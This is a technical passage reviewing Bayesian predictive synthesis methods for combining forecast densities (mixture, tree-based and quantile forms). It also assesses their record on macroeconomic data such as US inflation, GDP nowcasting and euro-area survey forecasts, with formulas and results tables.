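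Two of the paper's applications fit this explanation. The first forecasts the coming week's average of new COVID-19 cases in Tokyo during 2021, when cases rose and fell in several waves. Equal weights had an MSFE 50 per cent higher than BPS, and the BPS intercept was much more volatile than the other coefficients. The second forecasts global mean sea level from 2011 to 2020, which followed a steadier trend. Here the MSFE was 9 per cent higher with equal weights than with BPS, and 5 per cent higher with Mallows averaging.

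## Mixtures, trees and quantiles as alternatives to the regression

The regression is only one choice of synthesis function. It turns the agents' latent states into a single normal density, so it can lose two peaks or a skew present in every agent's density, and its coefficients usually move in small random steps. Mixture synthesis instead preserves the shapes of the agents' densities but rules out negative weights. Tree-based synthesis keeps the regression and its unrestricted weights, but lets the weights jump when economic conditions or the agents' forecasting records change. Quantile synthesis fits a separate regression to each part of the distribution and also leaves the weights unrestricted.

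### Weights that depend on the outcome

The linear pool gives each agent a fixed probability of being exactly right. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools*, let that probability depend on the value the agent names:

$$\alpha(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \omega_j(x_j)\,\delta_{x_j}(y) + \Big(1-\sum_{j} \omega_j(x_j)\Big)\,h_0(y).$$

Here $\delta_{x_j}(y)$ is a point mass at $x_j$, and $h_0$ is a baseline density that the decision maker supplies. To find the forecast, put this function into the synthesis formula. In agent $j$'s term, the other agents' densities integrate to one, and the point mass removes every value of $x_j$ except $y$:

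$$\int \omega_j(x_j)\,\delta_{x_j}(y)\,h_j(x_j)\,dx_j = \omega_j(y)\,h_j(y).$$

The forecast is therefore

$$p(y \mid \mathcal H) = c_0 h_0(y) + \sum_{j} \omega_j(y)\,h_j(y), \qquad c_0 = 1 - \sum_j \int \omega_j(y)\,h_j(y)\,dy .$$

Kapetanios and colleagues had proposed pools of this kind in 2015 on practical grounds, and the derivation shows which beliefs would justify using them. The weights are probabilities, so they cannot be negative.

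Suppose a model forecasts well only while inflation is low, and the decision maker gives it a weight of 0.8 for inflation below 4 per cent and 0.2 above. If the model's forecast is a normal density with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, its total weight is $0.8 \times 0.841 + 0.2 \times 0.159 = 0.70$, and the baseline receives the other 0.30. The weights also change the shape of the model's contribution, reducing the share above 4 per cent inflation from 16 to 4.5 per cent.

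The baseline covers the possibility that all the agents are wrong. Johnson and West call it a safe haven and suggest a fairly diffuse density. BMA has no counterpart, because it divides all the probability among the listed models. With Gaussian weights,

$$\omega_j(x_j) = q_j \exp\Big\{-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big)^{2}\Big\},$$

the decision maker trusts agent $j$ most near $\mu_j$, where its weight is $q_j$, and trusts it less further away. In an example with one agent, $q = 0.5$, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. A report with mean 1 and variance 0.1 receives a weight of 0.30. A report with the same variance and mean 2 receives only 0.08, and the baseline takes over most of the forecast.

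The weights can also depend on what the other agents say. Let $e_j$ be the gap between $x_j$ and the value that the other agents' states predict for it, and let $\nu_j$ be the variance of that gap. Johnson and West offer two opposite rules:

$$\omega_j(x) = q_j\, e^{-e_j^2/(2\nu_j)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega_j(x) = q_j\big(1 - d\,e^{-e_j^2/(2\nu_j)}\big), \quad 0 \le d \le 1.$$

The left-hand rule favours consensus, which makes sense if agreement is evidence of accuracy, while the right-hand rule penalises consensus and is better suited to agents that copy one another. Both rules depend on several agents' reports jointly, so a decision maker who specifies only the mean of each agent's reports cannot use them.

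Mixture synthesis can correct each agent's bias separately. If agent $j$ is $b_j$ points too high, the decision maker replaces $h_j(y)$ with $h_j(y+b_j)$, which shifts the density down by $b_j$. The combined forecast can then lie below every agent's forecast, even though no weight is negative. But these shifts do not depend on the gap between two forecasts, so they cannot replace a negative coefficient.

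### The euro–dollar study

Johnson and West test the consensus rule on the daily log price of the euro in dollars over 130 trading days from July to December 2016, a period that includes the US presidential election. Each day, three models forecast the price five trading days ahead. Two are autoregressions with drifting coefficients, one using the last two prices and the other the last five. The third extends a drifting linear trend. The baseline is an autoregression on the latest price alone. The biases, the correlations between agents and the base weights $q_j$ change over time.

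The table divides each method's root mean squared error and average log score by those of BPS. An error ratio above 1 and a log score ratio below 1 both favour BPS.

| Method | Error | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.05 | 0.965 |
| Equal weights, including baseline | 1.06 | 0.963 |
| BMA | 1.09 | 0.956 |
| BMA, including baseline | 1.08 | 0.956 |
| Baseline alone | 1.09 | 0.946 |
| Autoregression, two prices | 1.10 | 0.946 |
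| Autoregression, five prices | 1.11 | 0.945 |
| Linear trend | 1.15 | 0.886 |

Equal weights are a fairer benchmark than BMA, because BMA sets its weights by one-day-ahead accuracy, while the test is of five-day-ahead forecasts. The size of the log score ratios means little, since it depends on the units of the data. The sample is also small, because five-day forecasts made on successive days overlap, so 130 of them cover only 26 separate weeks.

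BPS gave the most weight to the linear trend model, which was the least accurate on its own. It relied on that model when the model's forecasts were close to what the autoregressions implied, and otherwise relied on the baseline. The autoregressions therefore affected the forecast even though they had very little weight themselves.

In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and West forecast the same exchange rate one day ahead over 100 trading days, using a rule that combined consensus and herding. Compared with BPS, BMA had a 1.4 per cent lower error and the autoregression on two prices had a 2.1 per cent lower error. In the final version, they explain that daily movements are mostly noise and that the models' forecasts differ more over a week. That is plausible, but one favourable result and one neutral result from the same few months are weak evidence for mixture synthesis.

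### Why Gaussian weights can become constant

In *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, Matano and Irie (2026) show that Gaussian weights are often too rigid to vary with the outcome. Suppose agent 1 predicts negative outcomes better and agent 2 predicts positive ones better. Ideally, each agent would have a weight of one for the outcomes it predicts better. But whatever the outcome, agent 1's weight can't exceed $q_1$ and agent 2's can't exceed $1-q_1$, so raising one limit lowers the other.

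Making the weights fall faster does not help, because the weight an agent loses goes to the baseline and not to the other agent. If the baseline is diffuse, this makes the forecast worse, so the best choice is a very large $\sigma_j$, which keeps the weights almost constant. With more data, the posterior concentrates on this choice and the weights become flatter.

In an example from Matano and Irie, a third of outcomes are negative and follow the left half of a zero-mean normal density with standard deviation 1. The rest are positive and follow the right half of one with standard deviation 2. Each of the two agents reports one of these normal densities in full. Matano and Irie try two baselines, a diffuse one with standard deviation 10 and one with the true mean and variance. The table gives expected log scores. The figures for the pools with constant and Gaussian weights are theirs, and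 the other three follow directly from the densities.

| Forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| True density | −1.824 |
| Gaussian weights, matched baseline | −1.829 |
| Matched baseline alone | −1.849 |
| Agent 1 below zero, agent 2 above | −1.881 |
| Gaussian weights, diffuse baseline | −1.957 |
| Constant weights | −1.958 |

With the diffuse baseline, Gaussian weights score barely better than constant ones. With the matched baseline they score very well, but the baseline has 58 per cent of the weight and would do nearly as well alone. The sharp switch at zero, which Matano and Irie treat as the ideal, scores lower than either. It assigns half the probability to negative outcomes, although their true share is a third. Weights can therefore have a good log score without favouring the right agent in each region, and even the ideal allocation may not score well.

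### Softmax weights and bias adjustment

Matano and Irie replace the Gaussian weights with softmax weights, which turn scores of any size into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\omega_j(x) = \frac{e^{\eta_j(x_j)}}{1+\sum_{k} e^{\eta_k(x_k)}}, \qquad \eta_j(x_j) = c_{j0} + c_{j1}x_j + c_{j2}x_j^2 .$$

The 1 in the denominator is the baseline's term, since the baseline's score is always zero. Weight that one agent loses now goes to the other agents as well as the baseline, and no agent's weight is capped below one. Suppose $\eta_1 = 0.6-2x_1$ and $\eta_2 = 0.6+2x_2$. If $x_1 = x_2 = -2$, agent 1 has a weight of 0.99. If both are 0, each agent has a weight of 0.39 and the baseline has 0.22. Linear scores can give an agent different weights at low and high outcomes, and the quadratic term can do the same for the centre and the tails.

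Matano and Irie's second change replaces each point mass $\delta_{x_j}$ with a normal density with mean $x_j - b_j$ and variance $v_j$. The shift $b_j$ corrects agent $j$'s bias, and $v_j$ widens the density if the agent is overconfident. The effects of both parameters overlap with those of the weights, since shifting an agent's density and reweighting parts of it can have similar effects. They therefore use informative priors for $b_j$ and $v_j$.

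They test these changes on simulated data from the same true density, but with agents whose means and standard deviations are wrong. The table shows average log scores on 10,000 new outcomes after fitting to 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, optimal weights | −2.209 | −2.097 | −2.069 |
| Gaussian weights | −1.995 | −1.905 | −1.828 |
| Softmax, linear scores | −1.960 | −1.868 | −1.821 |
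| Softmax, quadratic scores | −1.948 | −1.869 | −1.823 |

All the methods except the linear pool include the bias adjustment. After 1,000 outcomes the Gaussian weights were nearly constant, as the theory predicts, but their score was only 0.007 below that of the best softmax version, so most of the improvement over the linear pool must come from correcting the agents' densities. Softmax weights helped more when there was little data. In another simulation, one agent suited the centre of the distribution and the other suited the tails. The linear pool had the best score after 10 outcomes, but quadratic softmax weights scored 0.03 higher than it after 1,000. Each figure comes from a single simulated sample, so small differences may be due to chance.

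The application forecasts film revenues at two cinemas, the Brattle and Harvard Square. For each programme, one expert gave the quartiles of gross revenue and two values described as "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high". Matano and Irie take these two values as the 1 and 99 per cent points. They treat each of the five numbers as a point forecast from a separate agent, and the bias adjustment turns it into a density. They fit the synthesis to 52 programmes at the Brattle and 42 at Harvard Square, and test it on the next 26 and 21. The benchmark is the normal density whose quantiles best match the expert's five numbers.

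The table also reports the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

| Method | Brattle, log score | Brattle, CRPS | Harvard Square, log score | Harvard Square, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
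| Matched normal | −0.059 | 0.1410 | −0.325 | 0.1669 |
| Gaussian weights | −0.088 | 0.1403 | −0.263 | 0.1708 |
| Softmax, linear | −0.042 | 0.1378 | −0.216 | 0.1662 |
| Softmax, quadratic | −0.047 | 0.1376 | −0.213 | 0.1654 |

Softmax weights did best on every measure, but the CRPS was at most 2.4 per cent lower than the benchmark's. The linear version did about as well as the quadratic one even though its estimated weights were constant, so weights that vary with the outcome added little here. The benchmark also uses the expert's numbers without correction, while BPS is fitted to dozens of past outcomes. A matched normal with its own correction for past bias would have been a stricter test.

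### Weights from regression trees

Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, keep the regression and change how its coefficients move. Each coefficient has a constant part and a part that varies over time:

$$\theta_{jt} = \gamma_j + u_{jt}, \qquad u_{jt} \sim N\big(g(z_{jt}),\, \kappa_j\big).$$

The variables in $z_{jt}$ are weight modifiers. They can describe the agent, such as its latest error or the variance of its forecast, or the economy as a whole, such as financial conditions. The function $g$ is a regression tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the modifiers that ends in a number. That number is the prior mean for the coefficient, and $\kappa_j$ determines how far the coefficient may depart from it. The constant part has its own tree, and the intercept still follows a random walk. The coefficients can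 have any sign and any sum.

All the agents share the same tree, so two agents with similar modifiers have the same prior mean. This reduces the number of separate weights to estimate.

In an artificial example, the outcome depends on its previous value for 200 periods, then on its value two periods back for another 150. Agent 1 uses the model that suits the first stretch, and agent 2 the model that suits the second. For simplicity, the coefficients equal the numbers at the ends of the tree. The modifiers are the date and the agent's squared error and CRPS in the previous period. The estimated tree amounts to five rules.

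| Last squared error | Last CRPS | Period | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | Any | Any | 0.70 |
| 1.8 or more | Below 1.3 | Any | 0.05 |
| 1.8 or more | 1.3 or more | 1–41 | −0.06 |
| 1.8 or more | 1.3 or more | 42–200 | 0.15 |
| 1.8 or more | 1.3 or more | 201–350 | 0.72 |

Most of the weight moves to agent 2 after period 200, whereas a random walk would have adjusted gradually. But the last rule, which nobody would choose in advance, gives a large coefficient to an agent that has just done badly on both measures. The tree was fitted to all 350 periods, so the break was found with hindsight.

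Chernis and colleagues then apply the method to two sets of real forecasts. For euro-area GDP growth two quarters ahead, they combine 14 forecasters from the European Central Bank's survey and test the combined forecasts over 2005 to early 2021. The survey collects probabilities for ranges of growth as histograms, and the sampler draws latent states directly from them. For US consumer price inflation, they combine forecasts from 56 models, one quarter and one year ahead, and test them over 2000 to 2022. Each model uses past inflation and at most one of 27 economic indicators, with either a constant or a changing error variance.

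The comparison models are two regressions, one with constant coefficients and one with random-walk coefficients. Both shrink small effects towards zero, and the random-walk version uses this shrinkage in place of a discount factor. For euro-area growth, all the methods gave about equally accurate point forecasts, with differences generally around 3 per cent. The trees produced better density forecasts than the random-walk regression, but the constant-coefficient regression remained competitive. For US inflation, some of the trees also gave significantly better point forecasts than both regressions. Their advantage came mainly from the rise in inflation after the pandemic, when they shifted probability towards high inflation sooner.

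A single tree almost always did better than a sum of 250 trees, which is unusual for this kind of model. The preferred inflation model had few splits, on average 1.3 for the constant part of the coefficients and 1.6 for the changing part. Before the pandemic, it split mainly on features of the forecasts and on business-cycle indicators. In 2021 and 2022 it split more often on the date, in effect resetting the weights. The agents' forecasts could explain much of the rise in inflation once their weights changed.

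Some inflation models received large negative weights, which Chernis and colleagues also interpret as a hedge. The sum of the weights turned negative during the financial crisis and jumped in 2021–2022. Weights on the euro-area forecasters stayed closer to equal.

These results give some support for letting the weights change abruptly, but less than the best model's performance suggests. Chernis and colleagues tried 16 versions in each application, and the best one differed between the two. For growth, the best version used only the forecasters' average past scores and a changing error variance, while for inflation it used all the modifiers and a constant error variance. A decision maker in 2005 would not have known which to choose. Both rivals were regressions, so the study does not show how the trees compare with a simple average.

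### Separate weights for each quantile

A forecaster may predict typical growth well but give poor warning of recessions. Ordinary regression synthesis gives that forecaster one coefficient for the whole distribution. Kobayashi and colleagues instead estimate separate coefficients for each quantile, where the quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$. The synthesised quantile is

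$$Q_t(\tau) = \theta_{\tau t0} + \sum_{j} \theta_{\tau tj}\, x_{\tau tj},$$

where $x_{\tau tj}$ is now a latent value for agent $j$'s forecast of that quantile. The coefficients follow random walks and may be negative.

To estimate them, Kobayashi and colleagues replace the regression's normal errors with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma}\exp\{-\rho_\tau(\varepsilon/\sigma)\}, \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & u \ge 0\\ (\tau-1)u & u<0.\end{cases}$$

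For the 10 per cent quantile, the loss $\rho_\tau$ is 0.9 when the outcome is one point below the forecast and 0.1 when it is one point above. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of outcomes fall below the forecast, because raising the forecast slightly then adds as much loss for the outcomes below it as it removes for those above. Coefficients that keep the loss low give the outcomes a high density, so they receive more weight in the posterior. The asymmetric Laplace distribution can also be written as a normal distribution whose random mean and variance depend on a single variable. Once the sampler has drawn that variable, it can use the same forward and backward passes as in regression synthesis.

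The method repeats this for 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 per cent. Because each quantile is fitted separately, the estimated 10 per cent quantile can lie above the 15 per cent one. The asymmetric Laplace distribution also serves more to find quantiles than to describe the data, since outcomes cannot follow 19 such distributions at once.

The first application combines four quantile regressions (the agents) for US inflation and evaluates the forecasts from 2014 to 2019. For quarterly inflation, the synthesis had the best cumulative score for most of the period, both overall and with extra weight on high inflation. With extra weight on low inflation, it finished level with three of the four agents. Two agents had mostly positive weights, and the other two had negative or near-zero weights. The test stops before the inflation of 2021, when forecasts of the upper tail mattered most.

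The larger application covers GDP growth in 18 countries from 2010 to 2023. Three of the agents are quantile regressions for individual countries, and the fourth uses trees and common factors to forecast all the countries together. Kobayashi and colleagues apply the synthesis to each country separately and also develop a factor version, in which the coefficients for all 18 countries depend on five common factors per agent. The table gives each method's total score across the quantiles, divided by the fourth agent's total. Lower values are better.

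| Method | Quarterly growth | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, factor version | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Synthesis, each country separately | 1.030 | 0.897 |
| Best quantile regression | 1.034 | 0.796 |
| Tree and factor model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The factor version beat the best agent by 7.5 per cent for quarterly growth and about 5 per cent for annual growth, with similar results when the score emphasised either tail. The separate version did worse than the best agent for both. Before 2020 it had usually been the second-best method for quarterly growth, but it lost that position during the pandemic. Its discount factor of 0.85 leaves effectively about seven quarters of data for five coefficients, which is very little for estimating a tail. The gain thus seems to come more from sharing information across countries than from separate weights for each quantile. Even the factor version gained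 only 0.1 per cent for the United States. The study did not include ordinary regression synthesis in the comparison, so the benefit of separate quantile weights remains untested.

It does provide unusually clear evidence of a negative weight. For the 10 per cent quantile of US quarterly growth, the 95 per cent interval for one quantile regression's weight lay below zero through the 2000s and most of the 2010s, while another regression had a clearly positive weight over the same years. The two models use nearly the same predictors, which fits the argument that a negative weight on one agent can correct the errors of a similar one.

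### How the forms compare

| Form | Negative weights | What it can correct | Cost of fitting | What agents must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, random-walk coefficients | Yes | Shared bias, exaggerated forecasts, overconfidence | Gibbs sampler with standard steps | A density or simulated values |
| Mixture, Gaussian or softmax weights | No | Each agent's bias, and skill that varies with the outcome; overconfidence if the model adds width | More complicated sampler, sensitive to priors | A density; a point forecast is enough with bias adjustment |
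| Regression with trees | Yes | The same as the regression, plus abrupt changes in skill | Tree search, and a choice of modifiers | A density, plus a record of past scores for some modifiers |
| Quantile synthesis | Yes | Different errors in each part of the distribution | A separate sampler for each quantile | A forecast of each quantile and its uncertainty |

Mixture synthesis suits agents whose densities have informative shapes, such as two peaks, while the regression suits agents with related errors because it can subtract one forecast from another. Neither mixture study compares mixture synthesis with the regression, so the choice between them rests on these properties.

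The amount of computation depends mainly on how much simulation each form needs. With exact point masses, Johnson and West's sampler must estimate integrals by simulation within each of its steps. Matano and Irie avoid this by using normal densities in their bias adjustment, although they still ran each sampler for 100,000 iterations. Quantile synthesis uses only standard steps, and separate computers can handle different quantiles at the same time.

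Missing reports are a problem for all these methods. Chernis and colleagues dropped forecasters who had missed five or more consecutive quarters, which left 14 from a panel of over 100. They filled the remaining gaps with a normal density based on past GDP growth. In a mixture with constant weights, the baseline can take over an agent's weight while that agent is absent. This is harder with consensus weights, because the other agents' weights depend on the missing value. Johnson and colleagues predict an absent forecaster's latent state from those of the others. They designed this method for the regression, but tree-based synthesis could use it too if the absent agent's weight modifiers are still known.

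## The record in macroeconomic forecasting

Of all forms of BPS, the regression with drifting coefficients has the longest record on real economic data. McAlinn wrote or co-wrote four of the main studies, which cover US inflation, six US series forecast jointly, US GDP growth and a survey of euro-area forecasters. Other teams have run fewer tests, and BPS has done less well in them.

### US inflation from 1990 to 2014

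McAlinn and West forecast the annual percentage change in the US GDP price index, one quarter and four quarters ahead. Their four agents are regressions with drifting coefficients. Two use only past inflation, one with one lag and one with three. The other two add the short-term interest rate and the unemployment rate, again with one lag and three. They train the agents on data from 1961 to early 1977, then train the combination methods on the agents' forecasts until the end of 1989. The test covers the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014.

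The table compares Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) with Bayesian model averaging (BMA), equally weighted linear and logarithmic pools, and DeCo, a software package that combines densities with weights that change over time. DeCo has no log scores because it provides no formula for the combined density. A negative log predictive density ratio (LPDR) favours the version of BPS in the last row, which uses a separate regression for each horizon.

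| Forecast | MSFE, 1 quarter | LPDR, 1 quarter | MSFE, 4 quarters | LPDR, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one lag | 0.0634 | −13.8 | 0.4227 | −94.6 |
| Inflation, three lags | 0.0616 | −9.1 | 0.4208 | −105.9 |
| Three series, one lag | 0.0811 | −22.7 | 0.4880 | −98.5 |
| Three series, three lags | 0.0598 | −8.6 | 0.4156 | −97.8 |
| BMA | 0.0617 | −9.0 | 0.4882 | −100.3 |
| Linear pool | 0.0575 | −8.8 | 0.4275 | −80.5 |
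| Logarithmic pool | 0.0579 | −7.9 | 0.4275 | −97.8 |
| DeCo | 0.0571 | – | 0.4156 | – |
| One-quarter BPS, extended | – | – | 0.4001 | −166.0 |
| BPS for each horizon | 0.0512 | 0 | 0.3686 | 0 |

BPS had an MSFE 10 per cent below that of the best competing method one quarter ahead and 11 per cent below four quarters ahead. The typical error fell from 0.239 to 0.226 percentage points of inflation at one quarter and from 0.645 to 0.607 at four. The one-quarter forecast is easier because the forecaster already knows three of the four quarters in the annual change.

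A hundred quarters is a small sample for judging a difference of this size. If the errors of BPS and the linear pool are normal, the gap between their one-quarter MSFEs is about 1.8 standard errors when the errors have a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.3 when the correlation is 0.9. The four-quarter forecasts overlap, so they cover only 25 separate years.

For normal forecasts of the right width, the linear pool's larger one-quarter error would lower its log score by about 6 points over 100 quarters, and the actual gap is 8.8. At four quarters, however, the larger error accounts for only about 7 points of a gap of 80.5, and nearly all the rest must come from the width of the forecasts. McAlinn and West say that the agents' four-quarter densities were too narrow, and the linear pool probably did best among the rival methods because disagreement between agents widens its densities.

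The one-quarter regression failed for the same reason when it was extended to four quarters. Its point forecasts were better than every rival's, but its log score was 60 to 86 points below those of the seven rivals that had one.

Much of the gain came during crises, when the MSFE of BPS stayed roughly level while those of the other methods rose. By the start of 1990, BMA had almost all its weight on the agent with three lags of inflation. DeCo also weighted that agent heavily, and the DeCo weights barely changed afterwards. During the subprime crisis, the BPS weights shifted away from that agent, and the BPS intercept for four-quarter forecasts rose.

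McAlinn and West used the data as they stood in early 2015, after years of revision. Every method had this advantage, so it affects the size of the errors more than the ranking. But a decision maker in 2008 would have had to judge the agents against preliminary figures. McAlinn and West also chose the discount factors partly for forecast accuracy, which favours BPS to an unknown degree.

Bernaciak and Griffin (2022) repeated the one-quarter exercise in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* and confirmed the result. BPS had a mean log score of 0.06 per quarter, against −0.02 for the best agent. This difference adds up to 8 points over 100 quarters, close to the 8.6 in the table. The best alternative to BPS scored −0.01. It was a simple average of two or three agents, reselected each quarter by recent performance.

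On six dates, the mean of the BPS forecast was higher than all four agents' forecasts. Bernaciak and Griffin name the freedom to leave the agents' range as a key reason for BPS's success. This is plausible, since convex weights could not have produced those six forecasts. But a positive intercept or coefficients that sum to more than one can also push the forecast above every agent's, so the six dates are not evidence for negative weights in particular. Bernaciak and Griffin also do not say how much of the 8-point gap arose on those dates.

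### Six US series at once

A central bank needs forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates that fit together. McAlinn and colleagues extend BPS to several series by asking each agent for a joint density. Agent $j$'s latent state is then a list of values, one for each series, and series $r$ has its own regression:

$$y_{tr} = \theta_{tr0} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \theta_{trj}\,x_{trj} + \nu_{tr}, \qquad (\nu_{t1},\dots,\nu_{tq})' \sim N(0, V_t).$$

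Here $q$ is the number of series, and the matrix $V_t$ allows their residuals to be correlated. If inflation and wages tend to exceed their forecasts together, the joint forecast reflects that tendency. The sampler draws each agent's values for all the series together, which preserves the correlations in that agent's forecast.

The main advantage over BMA is that an agent can have a different coefficient for each series, whereas BMA gives each agent a single weight based on its joint density. In this study, the agent with one lag was the best at forecasting unemployment a month ahead and nearly the worst at forecasting wages, so no single weight could suit both series. However, each series in the joint regression responds only to forecasts of that same series, so an agent's unemployment forecast cannot directly shift the centre of the inflation forecast.

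The study uses monthly US data from 1986 to 2015 and tests the forecasts over the 180 months from 2001. The agents are five vector autoregressions with drifting coefficients, which differ only in their lags. They use lags of 1 month; 1 to 3 months; 1 to 12 months; 1, 3, 6 and 9 months; and 1, 6 and 12 months. With five agents and six series, BPS has 36 coefficients, including the intercepts.

The table divides the MSFE of BPS by that of the best agent for each series and horizon. Values below 1 favour BPS.

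| Series | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Wages | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Unemployment | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Consumption | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Investment | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Interest rate | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Comparing BPS with the best agent for each series is demanding in one respect, because a decision maker could not have known in advance which agent that would be. BPS beat the best agent in 15 of the 18 cases. It lost narrowly on unemployment at one month, and it lost on wages at both long horizons. The agent with one lag was far better than most of the others at forecasting wages a year ahead, and BPS, as a regression that starts from equal weights, may have been slow to shift weight away from the rest.

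The gains at one month are small, and those at 24 months reflect the agents' poor forecasts as much as the strength of BPS. The US federal funds rate stayed between zero and about 6 per cent throughout the test, so a forecaster who always predicted 3 per cent would have had an MSFE of at most about 9. At 24 months, the best agent's MSFE for the interest rate was 21.8 and BPS's was 5.5. BPS greatly improved on some very poor forecasts, but the study has no simple benchmark, such as a forecast of no change, to show whether the result was good. It also doesn't include a simple average of the agents. BMA is the only other combination method in the comparison, and at the two long horizons it put all its weight on the agent with one lag.

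BPS's lead in log score also grows with the forecast horizon. Summed over 180 months and all six series, its log score was 31 points higher than the best agent's at one month ahead, 119 points higher at 12 months and 446 points higher at 24. This pattern would be expected if the agents' long-range densities were too narrow. At 24 months, however, the 180 forecasts overlap so much that they amount to only seven or eight separate periods, one of which contains the financial crisis.

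McAlinn and colleagues report negative coefficients more openly than most BPS studies do. For wages one month ahead, the agent with twelve lags had a persistently negative coefficient, which they say offset the agents with short lags to some degree. For consumption, the agent with lags of 1, 3, 6 and 9 months had a negative coefficient almost throughout. These agents use the same six series and make similar errors, so the negative coefficients could reflect either a correction of the Bates and Granger kind or an arbitrary split between near-duplicates. Refitting the regression with non-negative coefficients would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study does not do this.

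### GDP before the official figure

Official GDP figures appear quarterly and with a delay, so economists use monthly data to estimate growth in the current quarter, a practice called nowcasting. *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting* (McAlinn, 2017) uses BPS to combine the densities that four agents produce for US GDP growth in the quarter. Three of the agents are regressions with drifting coefficients, which use the last three monthly values of industrial production, employment and capacity utilisation respectively. The fourth uses the last three quarters of GDP growth.

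In this design, the synthesis uses only quarterly densities, so an analyst could add a daily or weekly series without changing it. But each date within the quarter needs its own synthesis, as each forecast horizon does, because employment data may be a poor guide before the quarter begins and a good one two months into it.

McAlinn compares BPS with two established approaches. Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regresses quarterly growth on monthly values, here with constant coefficients estimated over the previous ten years. A mixed-frequency vector autoregression works at monthly frequency and fills in the missing months of GDP. For both approaches, McAlinn fits one model per monthly series and takes the simple average of the forecasts. The table covers the 100 quarters from 1991 to 2015. The forecasts in the first two columns use no monthly data from the quarter being forecast, and those in the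 last two use two months of it.

| Method | MSFE, no months | LPDR, no months | MSFE, two months | LPDR, two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past GDP growth only | 0.307 | −10.4 | 0.307 | −19.8 |
| Average of MIDAS regressions | 0.302 | −6.9 | 0.267 | −5.7 |
| Average of mixed-frequency autoregressions | 0.368 | −21.5 | 0.261 | −50.2 |
| BPS | 0.268 | 0 | 0.228 | 0 |

BPS had an MSFE 11 per cent below that of the best rival without monthly data and 13 per cent below with it. Adding the two months of data lowered BPS's own MSFE by 15 per cent. Its 50-point lead over the autoregressions comes mostly from their poor forecast densities. With two months of data, BPS led MIDAS by 5.7 points, slightly less than expected from its smaller error alone.

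The comparison does not isolate the synthesis step. The BPS agents have drifting coefficients and changing error variances, while the MIDAS regressions have neither. A simple average of the four BPS agents would have shown how much the synthesis added, but the study does not report one. McAlinn also chose the discount factors by their performance in the same testing period that the table covers. Without monthly data, the regression on past GDP growth was ahead until the financial crisis, so the final ranking depends heavily on one episode.

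With two months of data, the coefficient on industrial production rose over the years while the coefficient on capacity utilisation fell in nearly inverse proportion. McAlinn interprets this as a shift from manufacturing towards information technology. But the two series are closely related, and their latent states were the most dependent of any pair. Coefficients on such similar series can move in opposite directions without any change in the economy.

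Revisions are a serious problem for nowcasts because the newest monthly figures are the most likely to change. Chernis and Webley (2022), in *Nowcasting Canadian GDP with Density Combinations*, compared several ways of combining densities from 98 models of Canadian growth. They ran one test with the figures available at the time and another with later, revised figures cut off at each forecast date. The test with the original figures had a small sample, but its results pointed to the importance of revisions. They judged the combined densities accurate and reliable, and highlighted the risks that the densities indicated at the start of the pandemic.

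### Forecasters who come and go

Survey forecasts contain no hindsight because people submit them before the outcome is known, but forecasters participate irregularly. When a forecaster leaves, Johnson and colleagues predict the missing latent state from those of the other forecasters, which moves the absent forecaster's coefficient to similar forecasters and the intercept.

Adding a forecaster reverses the calculation. Suppose the current regression is $0.34 + 0.88x_1$ and a second forecaster joins with a coefficient of 0.2. If the decision maker expects states of 2 and 3 from the two forecasters, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the first coefficient falls to $0.88 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.70$ and the intercept to $0.34 - 0.2 \times (3 - 0.9 \times 2) = 0.10$. If the two forecasters then report means of 2 and 3, the combined forecast is still 2.1. The second forecaster changes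 the combined forecast only if its report differs from what the decision maker would expect given the first forecaster's report.

A new forecaster's coefficient needs a prior. Johnson and colleagues tried setting the prior mean to zero, to an equal share of the weight, and, for returning forecasters, to the coefficient's last value before they left. The choice made little difference for inflation, while their assumption about the correlation between forecasters mattered much more.

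The data are 99 quarters of year-ahead forecasts for the euro area. The first 42, with gaps filled by interpolation, are for setting up the methods, and the remaining 57 are for testing them. The table shows each method's root mean squared error divided by that of equal weights, and its total log score minus that of equal weights. Here a positive log score difference favours the method over equal weights. The ranges cover results under the three priors for newcomers.

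| Method | Inflation, error | Inflation, log score | Unemployment, error | Unemployment, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, last report carried forward | 1.03 | −8.4 | 1.05 | −3.2 |
| Equal weights, gaps filled with own average | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1.35 | 7.6 |
| Weights from past accuracy | 1.00 | −0.9 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| BPS, correlation 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 32 to 33 | 0.95 to 1.07 | 5 to 7 |
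| BPS, correlation 0 | 1.13 to 1.16 | 30 to 31 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 13 |

The paper's main text gives a relative error of 1.13 for inflation forecasts combined using weights based on past accuracy, but the detailed results in the supplement imply the 1.00 shown here.

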